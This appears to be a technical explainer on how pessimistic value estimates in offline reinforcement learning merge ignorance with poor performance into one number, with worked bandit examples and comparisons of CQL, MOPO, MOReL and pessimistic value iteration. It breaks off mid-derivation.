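# Telling ignorance from poor actions in conservative value estimation

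## What can a low value estimate mean?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Most agents estimate how much reward each action will bring. When an agent has little data on an action, many methods deliberately lower the estimate so that it is unlikely to exceed the true value. Researchers call this a conservative, or pessimistic, value estimate.

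A conservative value estimate can be low for two reasons. The agent may have tried the action hundreds of times and found it poor, or it may have tried the action only a handful of times, perhaps with good results, and the method lowered the estimate because the action was unfamiliar. The estimate alone doesn't show which of these happened. Whether that matters depends on how the agent uses the estimate.

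### States, actions and values

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as follows. At each step the agent observes a state (the position of a self-driving car, the condition of a patient) and takes an action (a change of direction, a choice of drug). It receives a reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the environment moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state or, for agents with a memory, after each history. The action value, or Q-value, is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy:

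$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\big]$$

Here π is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward t steps ahead, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them from data. In some problems it can collect the data itself by trying actions. In offline reinforcement learning it has a fixed dataset and cannot interact with the environment during training. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real problems take this form because experiments are often unsafe, illegal or costly. For example, a hospital has records of past treatments, but it cannot give patients drugs at random to see what happens. The policy that collected the dataset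 is called the behaviour policy. In the hospital, this is the way its doctors usually choose treatments.

Any behaviour policy leaves gaps in the data it collects. Coverage means how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. A common measure is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. A ratio near 1 means the data closely resemble what the policy itself would have produced, while an infinite ratio means the policy visits a pair that is missing from the data. Good coverage of every possible policy is hard to achieve. *An Intuitive Explanation of Offline Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Che, 2025) gives the example of Go, where almost every state-action pair is reachable by some policy, so covering them all takes an enormous dataset. In practice, a dataset covers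 some policies well and others hardly at all.

An out-of-distribution action is one that appears rarely or never in the dataset for the current state. Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the situations in the data and those the agent meets in use. A learned policy causes some of this shift itself by choosing differently from the behaviour policy, and Yin and colleagues note that small early departures can grow over a long sequence of decisions.

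### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data would shrink it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes themselves, which more data does not remove. Suppose a drug cures 30% of patients. After 10,000 patients, a doctor knows the cure rate almost exactly, so little epistemic uncertainty remains, but the doctor still cannot tell whether the next patient will recover. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, notes that someone who knew the exact probability of every outcome would have no epistemic uncertainty, however random the outcomes were.

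Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends partly on the model. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but an observer who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes. Likewise, if the hospital started recording a gene that determines who recovers on the drug, part of what looked like noise would become learnable. But radioactive decay stays random under any model, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out.

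Whether more data would shrink the uncertainty also depends on which data are collected. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. The task is to predict a label in the other region, where a single hidden bit determines every label. More coin flips carry no information about that bit, so the uncertainty stays at one bit however many are collected, but one observation from the other region would remove it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how data are collected, and distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. The second kind is common in offline learning. If a hospital never prescribes a certain drug, another ten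 years of its records will contain nothing about that drug.

### Three actions

The smallest case that shows the problem is a multi-armed bandit with one state and three actions, where each episode ends after one action. There are no later rewards, so an action's value is its average reward. Suppose each trial gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent has a log of 804 trials. Actions A and B have 400 trials each, with mean rewards of 0.50 and 0.30. Action C has 4 trials, three of which gave a reward of 1, so its mean is 0.75.

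The agent would pick C if it went by the mean alone. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad et al., 2021) gives an example where this rule fails badly. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other actions each give 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. If one of the others appears only once in the log and happens to give 1, its observed mean is 1, and the agent chooses it no matter how much data it has on the best action.

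The standard remedy is an uncertainty penalty, which the agent subtracts from the estimate and which shrinks as trials accumulate. If the penalty is $1/\sqrt{n}$ after n trials, subtracting it from the mean gives a lower confidence bound and adding it gives an upper one. Chen and colleagues note that offline methods use the lower bound to guard against overestimation, while agents that can explore often rank actions by the upper bound so that they try uncertain ones, a rule known as optimism.

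| Action | Trials | Mean | Penalty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B | 400 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| C | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 (capped) |

B and C tie at 0.25, but the agent has good evidence that B is poor and knows almost nothing about C. C has the highest upper bound and B has the lowest.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the mean of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 misses the true mean by t or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. For these intervals $t = 1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bound is $2e^{-2}$, about 0.27, for any n. Each interval therefore contains the true mean with probability at least about 73%. That is a fairly weak guarantee, and it is weaker still for all three intervals at once, where adding up the failure chances guarantees only about 19%. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty of $\sqrt{\log(2k/\delta)/(2n)}$,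 where k is the number of actions and δ is the total failure chance. With three actions and δ = 5%, this is roughly $1.55/\sqrt{n}$.

If the agent tries C 12 more times and C's mean stays the same, C will have 16 trials, a penalty of 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.50, which puts it ahead of A. It would pass A after eight of those trials. If the agent tried B 12 more times instead, and every trial paid 1, B's mean would rise only to 0.32 and its lower bound to 0.27, still short of A. Even many more trials would almost surely leave B behind A, because if B's true mean were as high as 0.45, the chance of seeing a mean of 0.30 or less over 400 trials would be below two in a hundred million.

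C's mean may fall with more trials. An action with a true success rate of 0.50 produces three or more successes in four trials about 31% of the time, so the log is only slight evidence that C is better than A. Twelve more trials would be much more informative. They would raise C's lower bound above A's current one about 65% of the time if C's true success rate is 0.75, and about 7% of the time if it is 0.50.

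The behaviour policy chose C about once in 200 trials, so collecting another 12 trials of C at that rate would take about 2,400 more trials. If we treat the frequencies in the log as the behaviour policy's true probabilities, the coverage ratio is about 2 for the policy "always A" and 201 for the policy "always C".

### Two facts in one number

Subtracting the width from the mean leaves the agent with one number for each action instead of two. A lower bound of 0.25 could come from a mean of 0.75 over 4 trials, 0.50 over 16, 0.35 over 100, or 0.30 over 400. The agent cannot tell which from the bound alone.

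Choosing a better penalty does not prevent such ties. The stricter penalty above separates B and C, but only by scoring the unfamiliar action, C, at −0.02, below the 0.22 it gives B, which is known to be poor. Other pairs tie instead, because any score that rises smoothly with the mean and falls with the width will give the same number to some well-known poor action and some barely known promising one.

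In the extreme case, an action has never been tried. The algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues assigns it a mean of 0 and a penalty of 1, for a score of −1. An action that earned no reward in 400 trials would score about −0.08. The algorithm therefore ranks the untried action below one that is almost certainly worthless, even though the untried action could turn out to be the best.

The merged number omits information that an agent needs when new data arrive. If B and C each get one more trial and both trials yield a reward of 1, B's lower bound, under the original $1/\sqrt{n}$ penalty, rises only from 0.25 to 0.252, while C's rises to 0.353. Over 12 more trials, B's lower bound must end up between 0.24 and 0.27, while C's could end up anywhere from −0.06 to 0.69. An agent that had stored only the two scores could not compute these updates, since it would not know how much weight to give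 the old trials.

### When one number is enough

Suppose the agent will get no data beyond the log, must choose once, and judges each action by the lowest value in its interval. Then it needs only the lower bounds. It picks A, whose lower bound is 0.45, and loses nothing by treating B and C alike, since both have a lower bound of 0.25. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) applies a similar standard to whole policies, choosing the one with the highest value in the worst case that is plausible given the data.

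An agent that instead judges actions by their average result, and starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, would estimate C at 0.67 and A at 0.50, and choose C. For a single final choice, it also needs only one number per action, but that number is a different one, and the agent cannot compute 0.67 from a score of 0.25.

With more than one decision to make, the agent needs both the mean and the width. Suppose 1,000 decisions remain and A's true mean reward is 0.50. Trying C 12 times loses at most 6 units of expected reward, in the case where C never gives any reward. If C's true mean is 0.75, switching to it for the other 988 decisions gains about 247 units. Trying B 12 times would lose around 2.4 units and almost certainly not change the agent's choice. The agent can't see this difference from the lower bounds, because they are equal. Similarly, an agent that can consult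 an expert should ask about C rather than B, because the answer could change its choice.

Practitioners must also decide whether to act on the data at all. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees that hold with a stated probability, advises those whose data has poor coverage to report intervals and to delay deployment until they can collect more. They can follow this advice only if they can see how wide the intervals are. A hospital with a low score for a new treatment plan needs to know whether to drop the plan or run a trial, and it cannot tell from a lower bound alone.

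In an example this small, the agent can avoid the difficulty by storing the trial count n with the mean and computing whichever bound the decision requires. Larger problems have too many states to count visits to each, so the agent has no n to store and must rely on a learned function to estimate values for situations that don't appear exactly in the data.

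## How do learning algorithms merge uncertainty into value?

In the three-action example, every episode ended after one action, so the agent could store each action's mean and trial count together. Those counts are not enough when actions have later consequences. The agent then computes values with a Bellman backup, which sets an action's value to its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the algorithm has already lowered the next state's value because it has little data there, the backup lowers the action's value too, and the action's own trial count does not reflect this.

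### Subtracting a penalty in every backup

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm that subtracts an uncertainty penalty each time it computes a value. With the discount factor γ, its update is

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s') - \Gamma(s,a), \qquad \hat V(s') = \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

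Here $\hat r(s,a)$ is the average logged reward for action a in state s, $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the share of logged trials of a in s that led to state s′, $\hat V(s')$ is the estimated value of the best action in s′, and Γ(s,a) is the penalty.

Jin and colleagues treat episodes of a fixed length. Their algorithm works backward from the last step to the first, so each value includes the penalties from later steps. Chen and colleagues describe the discounted version, which has no last step. Their algorithm starts every value at zero and repeats the update until the values settle. With γ = 0.9, 100 rounds bring every value within 0.0003 of its limit.

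With a probability fixed in advance, the penalty must cover the error in the estimated backup for every state and action at once. It covers only the error made in that one step, since errors from later steps enter through $\hat V$. Chen and colleagues give two count-based penalties. One is proportional to $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt{n})$. It includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ because a wrong guess about where an action leads can throw the estimate off by as much as the largest possible value, which is 10 when rewards are at most 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The other also uses the variance of the next state's value, so if two actions have equal counts, the one with more variable consequences gets the larger penalty. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore affects this penalty, which still shrinks as $n$ grows.

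In problems with too many states to count visits, Jin and colleagues can still compute a penalty if rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features φ(s,a):

$$\Gamma(s,a) = c\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_{i}\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^{\top}$$

where c is a constant and the sum runs over the logged state-action pairs. If every pair has a feature of its own, this reduces to $c/\sqrt{n+1}$. If pairs share features, an action that never occurred can still get a small penalty, because the data contain enough similar ones.

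### How a penalty spreads backwards

Suppose γ = 0.9, the penalty is $1/\sqrt{n}$, and an agent chooses between three actions, D, E and F. Action D has 10,000 trials, gives no reward and always leads to a room with a single exit. In all but 4 of those trials, the log stops on arrival, so the exit has only 4 trials, with a mean reward of 0.75. Action E ends the episode and has 400 trials with a mean reward of 0.40. Action F has 10,000 trials, gives no reward and leads to another room, whose exit has 10,000 trials and a mean reward of 0.26. Taking either exit ends the episode.

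| Action | Own trials | Value without penalties | Penalty on the action itself | Penalty carried back from the exit | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10,000 | 0.675 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.215 |
| E | 400 | 0.400 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.350 |
| F | 10,000 | 0.234 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.215 |

The exit behind D scores 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, so D scores 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.215. The agent picks E, although D would easily score highest without the penalties. D also ties with F, which leads to a room the agent knows is poor.

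The agent can predict almost exactly what D does, but it is uncertain about the exit's reward, and that uncertainty lowers D's value. More trials of D could raise its score by at most 0.01, while twelve more trials of the exit with the same mean would raise it to 0.44, ahead of E. Someone looking for the gap in the data would therefore have to search the states that follow D, because D's value and trial count don't show where the gap is.

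Penalties also add up along a path. If every step has 400 trials behind it, and so a penalty of 0.05, the discounted total over an endless path is 0.05/(1−γ) = 0.5. A single step with only 4 trials also has a penalty of 0.5. An agent that sees only the total cannot tell slight ignorance everywhere from severe ignorance in one place.

The version that Chen and colleagues describe adds one more tie, because it replaces negative values with zero. An action with no data always scores zero, because its penalty exceeds the largest value any action could have. An action that gives no reward and leads to none later also scores zero, even after a million trials.

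### The implicit penalty of conservative Q-learning

An explicit penalty requires a measure of uncertainty for every state and action, and an ordinary neural network does not supply one. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by changing the training objective. Their method, known as CQL, fits values to the data while pushing down the values of actions that the learned policy prefers and pushing up those of actions in the log. In each round it looks for the function Q that minimises

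$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{D},\,a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \hat{\mathcal B}\hat Q_k(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, π is the learned policy, β is the behaviour policy estimated from the data, $\hat{\mathcal B}\hat Q_k$ is the ordinary backup of the previous round's values, and α sets the strength of the push.

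With a table that has a separate entry for each state-action pair, one can solve for each entry on its own. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha(\pi - \beta) + \beta\,(Q - \hat{\mathcal B}\hat Q_k) = 0$, and therefore

$$\hat Q_{k+1}(s,a) = \hat{\mathcal B}\hat Q_k(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

So CQL subtracts a penalty, which spreads backwards through later backups just as Γ does. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) calls the ratio term CQL's implicit uncertainty function, but the term contains no trial count. The table compares it with a count-based penalty when the learned policy picks the action half the time.

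| Visits to the state | Trials of the action | β | Count-based penalty, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | CQL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 49α |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 49α |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.32 | −0.5α |

At a fixed α, the term measures how rare an action is under the behaviour policy. An action that makes up 1% of the choices in a state gets a penalty of 49α whether the log holds ten trials of it or ten thousand. An action that the behaviour policy always took gets a small bonus even if the agent has seen the state only ten times. Rare actions are often the ones the agent knows least about, since they tend to have few trials, but in a large dataset a rare action can have enough trials for the agent to estimate its value well.

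The penalty also changes with the learned policy. If the policy reduces its use of the rare action from 50% to 1%, the penalty falls from 49α to zero, although the agent has learned nothing new about the action.

Kumar and colleagues' own guarantee shows how α ought to vary. They prove that the learned policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value if

$$\alpha > \frac{C\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot \max_{s}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)}$$

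where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, n(s) is the number of visits to state s, and C depends on how noisy the rewards and transitions are. For given policies, if every state has a thousand times as much data, the required α falls by a factor of about 32. A count-based penalty falls by the same factor between the first two rows of the table. A practitioner who lowered α at this rate would get a penalty that reflects the overall amount of data.

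It still would not reflect the amount of data on a particular action. A single α applies to the whole dataset, and because of the maximum in the formula, one rarely visited state can keep α high everywhere. The condition also sets only a minimum for α, and nothing in the training objective lowers α as data accumulate. The guarantee covers only the average value under the learned policy in each state. The estimated value of an individual action may be too high or too low, so it cannot serve as that action's lower confidence bound.

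The formula assumes that every action occurs at least occasionally in every logged state. When values are stored in a table, an action with β = 0 has no data to keep its value up, so the objective would push that value down without limit. A neural network shares its parameters across actions, so the value stops falling at a point that depends largely on how the network generalises. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore warn that CQL with neural networks may behave differently from the formula.

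*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) gives a case where lowering the values of actions missing from the data helps. Jeen removed every leftward move from a maze dataset and trained agents to reach two different goals. A standard method overestimated the values of the missing actions and reached neither goal, while a version that lowers those values reached both. Its low value for moving left comes from a gap in the data, which contains no evidence that moving left is bad. The agent still did better by avoiding the move because it had no way to test it.

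CQL's penalty compares actions within a state but doesn't account for how familiar the state is. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, extend it to unfamiliar states. They train several models to predict what happens next, use the models' disagreement to find states unlike the data, and add a term that lowers the values there, most strongly where both disagreement and estimated value are high. Their method therefore computes a separate measure of ignorance but uses it only during training, and the finished value function contains only the resulting values.

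Value estimates can also be too cautious. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces CQL's one-step backup with one that uses several steps of a logged trajectory, which brings the values closer to those of the behaviour policy. Kim and Oh report that this reduces excessive pessimism and gives better results than one-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets.

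### Penalties inside a learned model

Some algorithms first learn a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then train the policy inside the model. The policy may then learn to seek out states where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) and *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) both prevent this by penalizing the policy for entering unfamiliar parts of the model.

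MOReL sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known only if the algorithm can guarantee that the model's predictions there are close to the truth. Any unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which pays −κ at every step. The value of an unknown pair is therefore

$$r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and κ = 1, the value of an unknown pair is its immediate reward minus 9. If real rewards lie between −1 and 1, −9 is the worst possible discounted future return. All unknown pairs with the same immediate reward get the same value, regardless of what the model predicts would follow.

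Kidambi and colleagues point out that the model may be accurate for a state-action pair that the algorithm labels unknown, because the label means only that the algorithm cannot guarantee the model's accuracy there. Computing the true error would require the true environment, so the practical version uses an ensemble of several models trained on the same data. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this version labels a pair unknown when two of the models predict next states further apart than a threshold.

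HALT can also reduce the values of earlier actions, by an amount that depends on how soon the policy takes an unknown action. If the model is otherwise exact and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the reduction is at most $20 \times 0.9^T$ for a policy that first takes an unknown action after T steps, which is about 7 for T = 10 and 0.1 for T = 50.

Researchers still use this construction. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant in which the absorbing state gives zero reward instead of a large negative one. Zero reward deters the agent only if it could have earned more elsewhere. In a task with a reward of −1 for every step, the agent would have an incentive to enter a state that gives zero forever.

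MOPO has no dividing line between known and unknown. It subtracts a penalty from every reward in the model:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where u(s,a) estimates the model's error and λ sets the weight. The argument for this begins with an exact identity. A policy's return in the model differs from its true return by a discounted sum, over the states and actions it meets in the model, of the difference in value between the model's predicted next states and the real ones. The difference at one step is at most the size of the model's error times the largest possible value. If u is never smaller than the true error, subtracting λu with λ = γ/(1−γ), for rewards between −1 and 1, makes the return in the model a lower bound on the true return. At γ = 0.9, λ is 9.

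In practice Yu and colleagues have no such guaranteed u. They train an ensemble in which each network predicts both a next state and a standard deviation, and they set u to the largest of those standard deviations, intending it to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose an action throws the agent to a random position, and the log contains 10,000 examples of it. Every network correctly predicts a wide spread, so u remains large however many more examples are added. An action can therefore score low under MOPO because it is poor, because it is unfamiliar, or because its outcome is random, even when the networks have learned that randomness accurately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic and measured by disagreement within an ensemble, but the original method uses the largest predicted standard deviation,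 which can be high even when all the networks agree.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that penalties of this type track the model's errors better than they track distance from the data. This can help because a model may predict correctly in places the data never reached. Yu and colleagues tested this with their method, MOPO, using data from a simulated cheetah that had learned to run but rewarding it for jumping. MOPO reached an average return of 4,017, against 1,809 for the best logged episode and 1,070 for the best of the model-free offline methods they compared. The same model-based method without a penalty reached 2,971, so the penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. On another dataset, which mixed expert and mediocre runs of a hopping robot, MOPO scored 24 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while copying the logged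 actions scored 112.

MOPO and MOReL both merge ignorance into value, but they differ in what happens after a single uncertain step. MOPO penalizes the step but lets the policy continue through familiar states, whereas MOReL ends the useful part of the episode there. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups MOPO with pessimistic value iteration because both subtract an amount that varies with the uncertainty.

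A penalty on rewards is also easy to separate out again. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) writes the penalised value in MOPO as an expected sum of rewards minus an expected sum of uncertainty penalties. MOPO trains on the difference alone, but an agent could learn the two sums as separate value functions for the same policy and subtract one from the other only when choosing an action. In the earlier example, it would store a reward sum of 0.675 and a penalty sum of 0.46 for D, and 0.234 and 0.019 for F. The two actions would still tie at 0.215, but the separate values would show that D has both the higher expected reward and the larger uncertainty penalty.

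### Taking the smaller of two values

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms, including the widely used TD3 and SAC, train two networks to estimate action values and use the smaller estimate in the backup. The usual aim is to guard against overestimation. The smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them:

$$\min(Q_1, Q_2) = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}$$

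The method therefore penalizes uncertainty, with half the difference between the networks' estimates serving as Γ. Estimates of 0.26 and 0.25 give a value of 0.25, and so do estimates of 1.25 and 0.25.

The backup removes much of the disagreement between the two networks, even though the agent keeps both. Suppose the networks value the exit behind D at 1.00 and 0.50. The backup uses the smaller value, so both networks learn the same target for D, 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. Averaging the two estimates for the exit would have given 0.675, so the disagreement about the exit has lowered D's value by 0.225. If both networks fit the target well, their estimates for D no longer show any disagreement. Even at the exit, the gap between the estimates is informative only to the extent that the networks are independent, and two networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

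### Uncertainty-aware and proximal penalties

Buckman and colleagues divide pessimistic methods into two families. An uncertainty-aware method subtracts an estimate of how wrong the backup might be, as pessimistic value iteration does. A proximal method subtracts an amount that grows with the distance between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. They measure this distance in each state by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities.

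They show that a proximal penalty is an uncertainty-aware penalty with the crudest possible measure of uncertainty. It treats the value of every departure from the behaviour policy as completely unknown, however much data the agent has. They count CQL among the proximal methods, and a theorem in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* supports this. It shows that the policy CQL favours maximises the return estimated from the data, minus α/(1−γ) times the average over visited states of

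$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge.

In an example with one state and two actions, the better action has a mean reward of 0.6 and the other has a mean reward of 0.5. The behaviour policy takes the better action 1% of the time. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, an uncertainty-aware agent switches to the better action once the log holds about 81 trials of it, or roughly 8,100 decisions in all. For a proximal agent with a total-variation penalty, each percentage point moved to the better action gains 0.001 in reward and adds 0.01α to the penalty. If α is above 0.1, the agent stays with the behaviour policy even after a billion trials, because more data do not change the gain or the penalty. Under CQL's distance with α = 0.01, the best policy takes the better action about 6% of the time.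 It always takes that action only if α is at most 0.0005.

Buckman and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small gridworld, where they increased the dataset from 1 transition to 200,000. The uncertainty-aware algorithm approached the best policy as the data grew, while the proximal one levelled off below it. They also ran a proximal algorithm with neural networks on simplified Atari games. In one game, Freeway, it barely improved on copying the data, although an algorithm with no pessimism played almost perfectly.

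These results favour uncertainty-aware penalties when the uncertainty estimates are good. The gridworld agent could count visits, but in 2020 Buckman and colleagues thought only the crudest uncertainty measure was available for neural networks, so they still considered proximal methods useful there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues later tried subtracting ensemble-based uncertainty estimates from values and found a weakness. If the estimator assigns too little uncertainty to an unfamiliar action, a larger α does not protect the agent, because it steers the policy towards such errors. A proximal method with a very large α at least falls back on the behaviour policy.

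Their own algorithm, deep-SPIBB, combines the two ideas. It subtracts nothing in the backup, and instead limits how far the policy may move from the behaviour policy:

$$\sum_a u(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\beta(a\mid s)\big| \le \epsilon$$

The policy is allowed to change a lot where uncertainty is low but only a little where it is high. In tests on two simple control tasks and several Atari games, limiting the policy this way consistently beat subtracting the same uncertainty estimates from the values. It also keeps the uncertainty u separate from the value, so the agent can still consult it.

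One possible fix for proximal methods is to reduce α as the dataset grows, in line with CQL's guarantee. Buckman and colleagues object that the right rate depends on how uncertain the agent still is, so a principled schedule needs an uncertainty estimate, and an algorithm that has one could use it directly. Tuning α by trial and error does not solve the problem either, because it requires running the candidate policies in the real environment, which is not allowed in the offline setting.

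## Is pessimism justified when no more data can be collected?

An agent that will never get more data has little use for the information that an uncertainty penalty discards, but that alone doesn't justify the penalty. The agent could instead choose the policy with the highest estimate. The main argument for pessimism is that choosing the highest estimate can work badly even when every estimate is unbiased.

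### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be much too high, so the winner's error is positive on average. In one of their examples, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. Smith and Winkler later corrected some of their simulated figures, but the corrected figures still show the disappointment shrinking as the options' true values move apart.

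The chooser in this example loses nothing, since all three options are equally good. The curse is more harmful when the data are uneven, as in the earlier case of a poor action that looked best after one lucky trial. In a version by Chen and colleagues, the better action has a mean reward of 1, and the worse one, tried only once, has a mean of 0. Both have normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The single trial exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, so choosing the action with the highest observed mean loses at least about 0.16 in reward on average.

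An alternative to a lower confidence bound is the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend, which combines each estimate with what the agent expected before it saw the data. In the three-action example, A succeeded in 200 of 400 trials and C in 3 of 4. Suppose the agent has seen many similar actions and expects a success rate of about 0.3, with as much confidence as ten trials would give. Its estimate for C is then (3 + 3)/(4 + 10) = 0.43 and its estimate for A is 0.495, so it picks A. If similar actions usually succeed 60% of the time instead, its estimate for C is 0.64 and it picks C.

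The Bayesian correction pulls an estimate based on little data towards the value of a typical action, whereas a lower bound pulls it towards the lowest plausible value. The curse is a reason to correct high estimates based on little data, but not to push them below what the agent actually expects. However, the Bayesian correction removes the disappointment only if the prior matches how often good actions really occur, which an agent with a fixed dataset may be unable to check.

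### Why overestimates cost more than underestimates

Buckman and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any decision made by maximising an estimate. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and $\hat f(x)$ its estimate, let x* be the best option, and let $\hat x$ be the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_x\Big(\big[f(x^*) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x) - \hat f(x)\big]\Big) + \sup_x\big(\hat f(x) - f(x)\big)$$

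The left side is the regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. The infimum on the right is small if at least one option is both nearly the best and not much underestimated. The supremum is the largest overestimate of any option, so it is small only if the agent does not overestimate any option by much.

One overestimate can do far more harm than 99 underestimates. Suppose an agent chooses the policy with the highest estimated value from 100 policies, the best of which is worth 0.80. If 99 of its estimates are exact but it scores a policy worth 0.10 at 0.90, it picks that policy and loses 0.70. If it instead scores 99 policies 0.50 too low, including the best one, and correctly scores the remaining policy at 0.78, it picks that policy and loses only 0.02.

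For learning from a fixed dataset, let w(π) be an amount that, with high probability, the error in policy π's estimated value does not exceed. An algorithm that subtracts a fraction α of the uncertainty has regret of at most

$$\inf_{\pi}\big(V^{*} - V^{\pi} + (1+\alpha)\,w(\pi)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\sup_{\pi} w(\pi)$$

where V* is the value of the best policy. Suppose the dataset pins down the best policy's value to within 0.02, but some other policy's value only to within 0.60. Without pessimism (α = 0) the bound is 0.62. With full pessimism (α = 1) the supremum disappears and the bound is 0.04.

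These are worst-case bounds, and an algorithm without pessimism may do much better in a particular problem. Buckman and colleagues argue that in realistic problems it usually won't. There are far more policies than data points, so most policies have uncertain values, and most are also bad. Ten states and four actions already give over a million deterministic policies. An algorithm without pessimism will overestimate some policies and probably pick a bad one, since good ones are rare. This argument depends on the mathematics and on the empirical claim that most unfamiliar policies are poor.

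Pessimism also has an advantage over copying the data. If a log contains a few expert runs and many random ones, an agent that imitates the average behaviour gets worse as the random runs accumulate. Buckman and colleagues note that an uncertainty-aware pessimistic agent would still behave much like the expert.

### Which part of the loss a penalty removes

Jin and colleagues split the regret exactly into three parts. For each state and action, let ι be the result of the true Bellman backup minus the agent's estimate, so that ι is positive where the estimate is too low. Adding up over the steps h of an episode gives

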